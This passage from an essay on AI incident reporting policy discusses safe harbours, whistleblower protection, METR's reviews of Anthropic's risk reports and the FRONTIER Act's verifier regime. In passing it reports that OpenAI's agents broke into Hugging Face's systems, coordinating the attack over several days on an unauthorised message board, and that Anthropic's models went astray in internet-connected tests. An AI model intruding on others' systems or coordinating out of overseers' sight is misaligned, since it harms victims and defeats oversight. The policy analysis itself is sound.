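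Secrecy also keeps one lab's report from prompting others to search their records, as OpenAI's report prompted Anthropic to do. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report in California, the law would have let officials forward it to various parts of government, but it does not list other labs as recipients. A state office could send anonymized alerts, as NASA does, warning every lab within days to check whether its test environments can reach the internet.

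The public has a stronger claim to know the name of a lab than the name of a pilot. Customers choose between labs, whereas passengers rarely choose their pilot, and legislators have to decide how much freedom labs should have. People whose systems a model entered also need to know which lab was responsible. NASA's promise protects individuals, and the closest equivalent to a pilot is the engineer who left a test connected to the internet, while the lab is more like the airline. A rule that names the lab but shields the engineer from dismissal or prosecution would use the part of the aviation system that transfers best.

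The FRONTIER Act has a workable compromise for safety frameworks and reports on new models, but not for incident reports. A lab may redact trade secrets and security details when it publishes these documents, but it must describe and justify each redaction, keep the original for at least five years and send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. Incident reports have no redacted public version, only anonymised totals in an annual report to Congress and the president from 2028. Lawmakers could require a lab to publish a short summary of each incident under its own name once it has fixed the flaw, and to give the remaining details to the regulator.

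A summary that names the company would bring back some of the disclosure penalty, and one with little detail invites the complaint Senator Hawley made about OpenAI's redactions. The regulator would therefore need to be able to say publicly that it had read the full report and whether it found the summary fair.

### A safe harbour that leaves victims their rights

The 2022 cyberattack law contains a safe harbour. Governments may not use information they obtained solely through a company's report to take enforcement action against that company, and courts may not admit the report as evidence. The safe harbour has no track record yet because officials have taken years to settle which incidents companies must report. Aviation offers better evidence that such protections encourage reporting, but that evidence comes from individual pilots who could lose their licences, and nobody has tested the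 idea on companies with billions of dollars at stake.

The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would send incident reports to officials who can act against the lab. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports and could sue labs that break the reporting rules. According to Trahan's office, the bill also preserves laws that apply to businesses in general, so a state could presumably still bring a consumer-protection case like Florida's. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department receives the reports, could provisionally suspend a model for up to 45 days if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power may be necessary, but a lab's lawyers would consider it before filing a report. The FAA had NASA collect pilots' reports because of a similar concern, that pilots would hesitate to report to the agency that could penalize them.

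The strongest objection to a safe harbour is that it could protect reckless companies at the expense of the people they harm. If OpenAI tested its models carelessly, as California's lawsuit alleges, immunity would let it escape a fair penalty by confessing promptly.

A narrower promise would address most of these objections. The law could bar officials and plaintiffs from using the report itself but let them use any other evidence. California could still have sued over Hugging Face using Hugging Face's 23-page account. Victims would keep their right to compensation, and a lab would lose the protection if it had knowingly taken a serious risk or missed the deadline.

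This narrower promise is worth less to a lab and may not be enough to persuade it to report, since lawsuits against some doctors rose after apology laws gave them similar protection. In the invented example, it would leave the cost of reporting between 5 and 40. If the cost were above 20, even a $100 million fine would not make reporting cheaper than silence.

Fines for silence can make disclosure the safer choice if they are set well above what a company stands to lose by reporting. Most of the labs concerned can afford a $1 million fine, whereas a fine set as a percentage of turnover scales with the company. But very large fines encourage labs to send the regulator many trivial reports and to adopt narrow internal definitions of an incident. They also do little where detection is weak, and employees are the most likely source of detection inside a lab.

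### Employees who can speak

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on the response.

Suppose that ten people at the lab know about the break-in and each has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reveals it is about 18 per cent. If legal protection doubles each person's chance, the combined chance rises to about 34 per cent. Either figure would make reporting worthwhile in the second row of the table. A lab's secret becomes much harder to keep as more people know it, and a small change in each person's willingness to speak can matter more than a larger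 fine.

The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes engineers on other teams and the staff of contractors such as Irregular, which set up the tests in which Anthropic's models went astray. An employee who revealed a break-in that hurt nobody might also be unprotected, because the break-in might be neither a catastrophic danger nor a breach of the law. Wider protection would close these gaps but would also lead to more leaks of genuine trade secrets. Labs might respond by telling fewer people about incidents, which would make the incidents harder to fix.

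### What outside checks have found

Andrew Freedman, who heads the organisation Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that disclosure should not depend on a lab's goodwill. They credit OpenAI and Anthropic for disclosing their incidents but point out that no independent institution would have discovered them, confirmed what happened or required the companies to tell anyone. The public therefore has to trust that the companies will disclose the next incident too. Freedman and Hadfield compare this with other industries, where Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft may fly and companies do not approve their own accounts.

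Their claim is too strong for the OpenAI case, because Hugging Face had detected and announced the intrusion itself. They concede that several organisations happened to notice it. The argument holds for the Anthropic incidents, because the victims Anthropic reached had not noticed them.

Existing outside checks give some idea of what a requirement would add. Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing records for METR, so the prospect of outside review improved its search.

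In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions.

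METR then got much deeper access for two reviews in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the risk report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

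The public sentence was defensible, but it left out the doubt. If a rule requires only a public summary, companies will write many sentences like it, so it makes sense to have someone compare the two versions.

However, the outside reader may not be able to pass on what it learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that material had been redacted and list important evidence it was not free to discuss. A law could reasonably give every evaluator this right, since it puts little burden on a lab and lets readers see how much they are taking on trust.

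Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that readers should have to take as little as possible on trust. Cotra thinks labs' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, so investigators should produce evidence and publish it. Rival labs could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could join the debate, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators were. Cotra's example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. They published their methods, but not their prompts or code.

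AI companies can probably publish evidence about an incident more easily than evidence about research speed, because it gives rivals less commercial advantage. It may help attackers more, so companies would still have to withhold some technical detail until the victims had repaired their systems.

The main objection to the present arrangement is that METR has no power. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges argues that accountants with ties this close would have to step aside from an audit. SE Gyges also considers METR understaffed, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR's published reviews are evidence against the suspicion that it is too friendly, since they contradict Anthropic on matters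 the company would have preferred to settle. But METR still lacks power, because a lab that dislikes its reviews can stop inviting them.

The FRONTIER Act would remove that choice for the largest labs, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier, give it unredacted records and let it assess how the lab handles catastrophic risk at least every six months. The verifier would send its report to the government and the lab at the same time, so the lab could not suppress it. A verifier could lose its licence if it misled the government or approved inadequate safeguards. Smaller labs would need only an annual audit, and they could not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

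The lab would still hire its own verifier, as companies hire their own auditors, and a verifier who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this with rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent. The Institute for Security and Technology identifies a further problem with a different proposal, under which a government body would test models before release. If the testers missed their deadline, the lab could release its model anyway, so the check would depend on the body having the staff to finish on time.

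Verifiers would face the same shortage. Investigating the Hugging Face break-in, a single incident at one lab, took three people. Under the bill, every very large developer would need continuous assessment within about a year of the first suitable licence. Freedman and Hadfield expect the law to create a profession of independent experts, but acknowledge that most people with the right knowledge now work for the labs.
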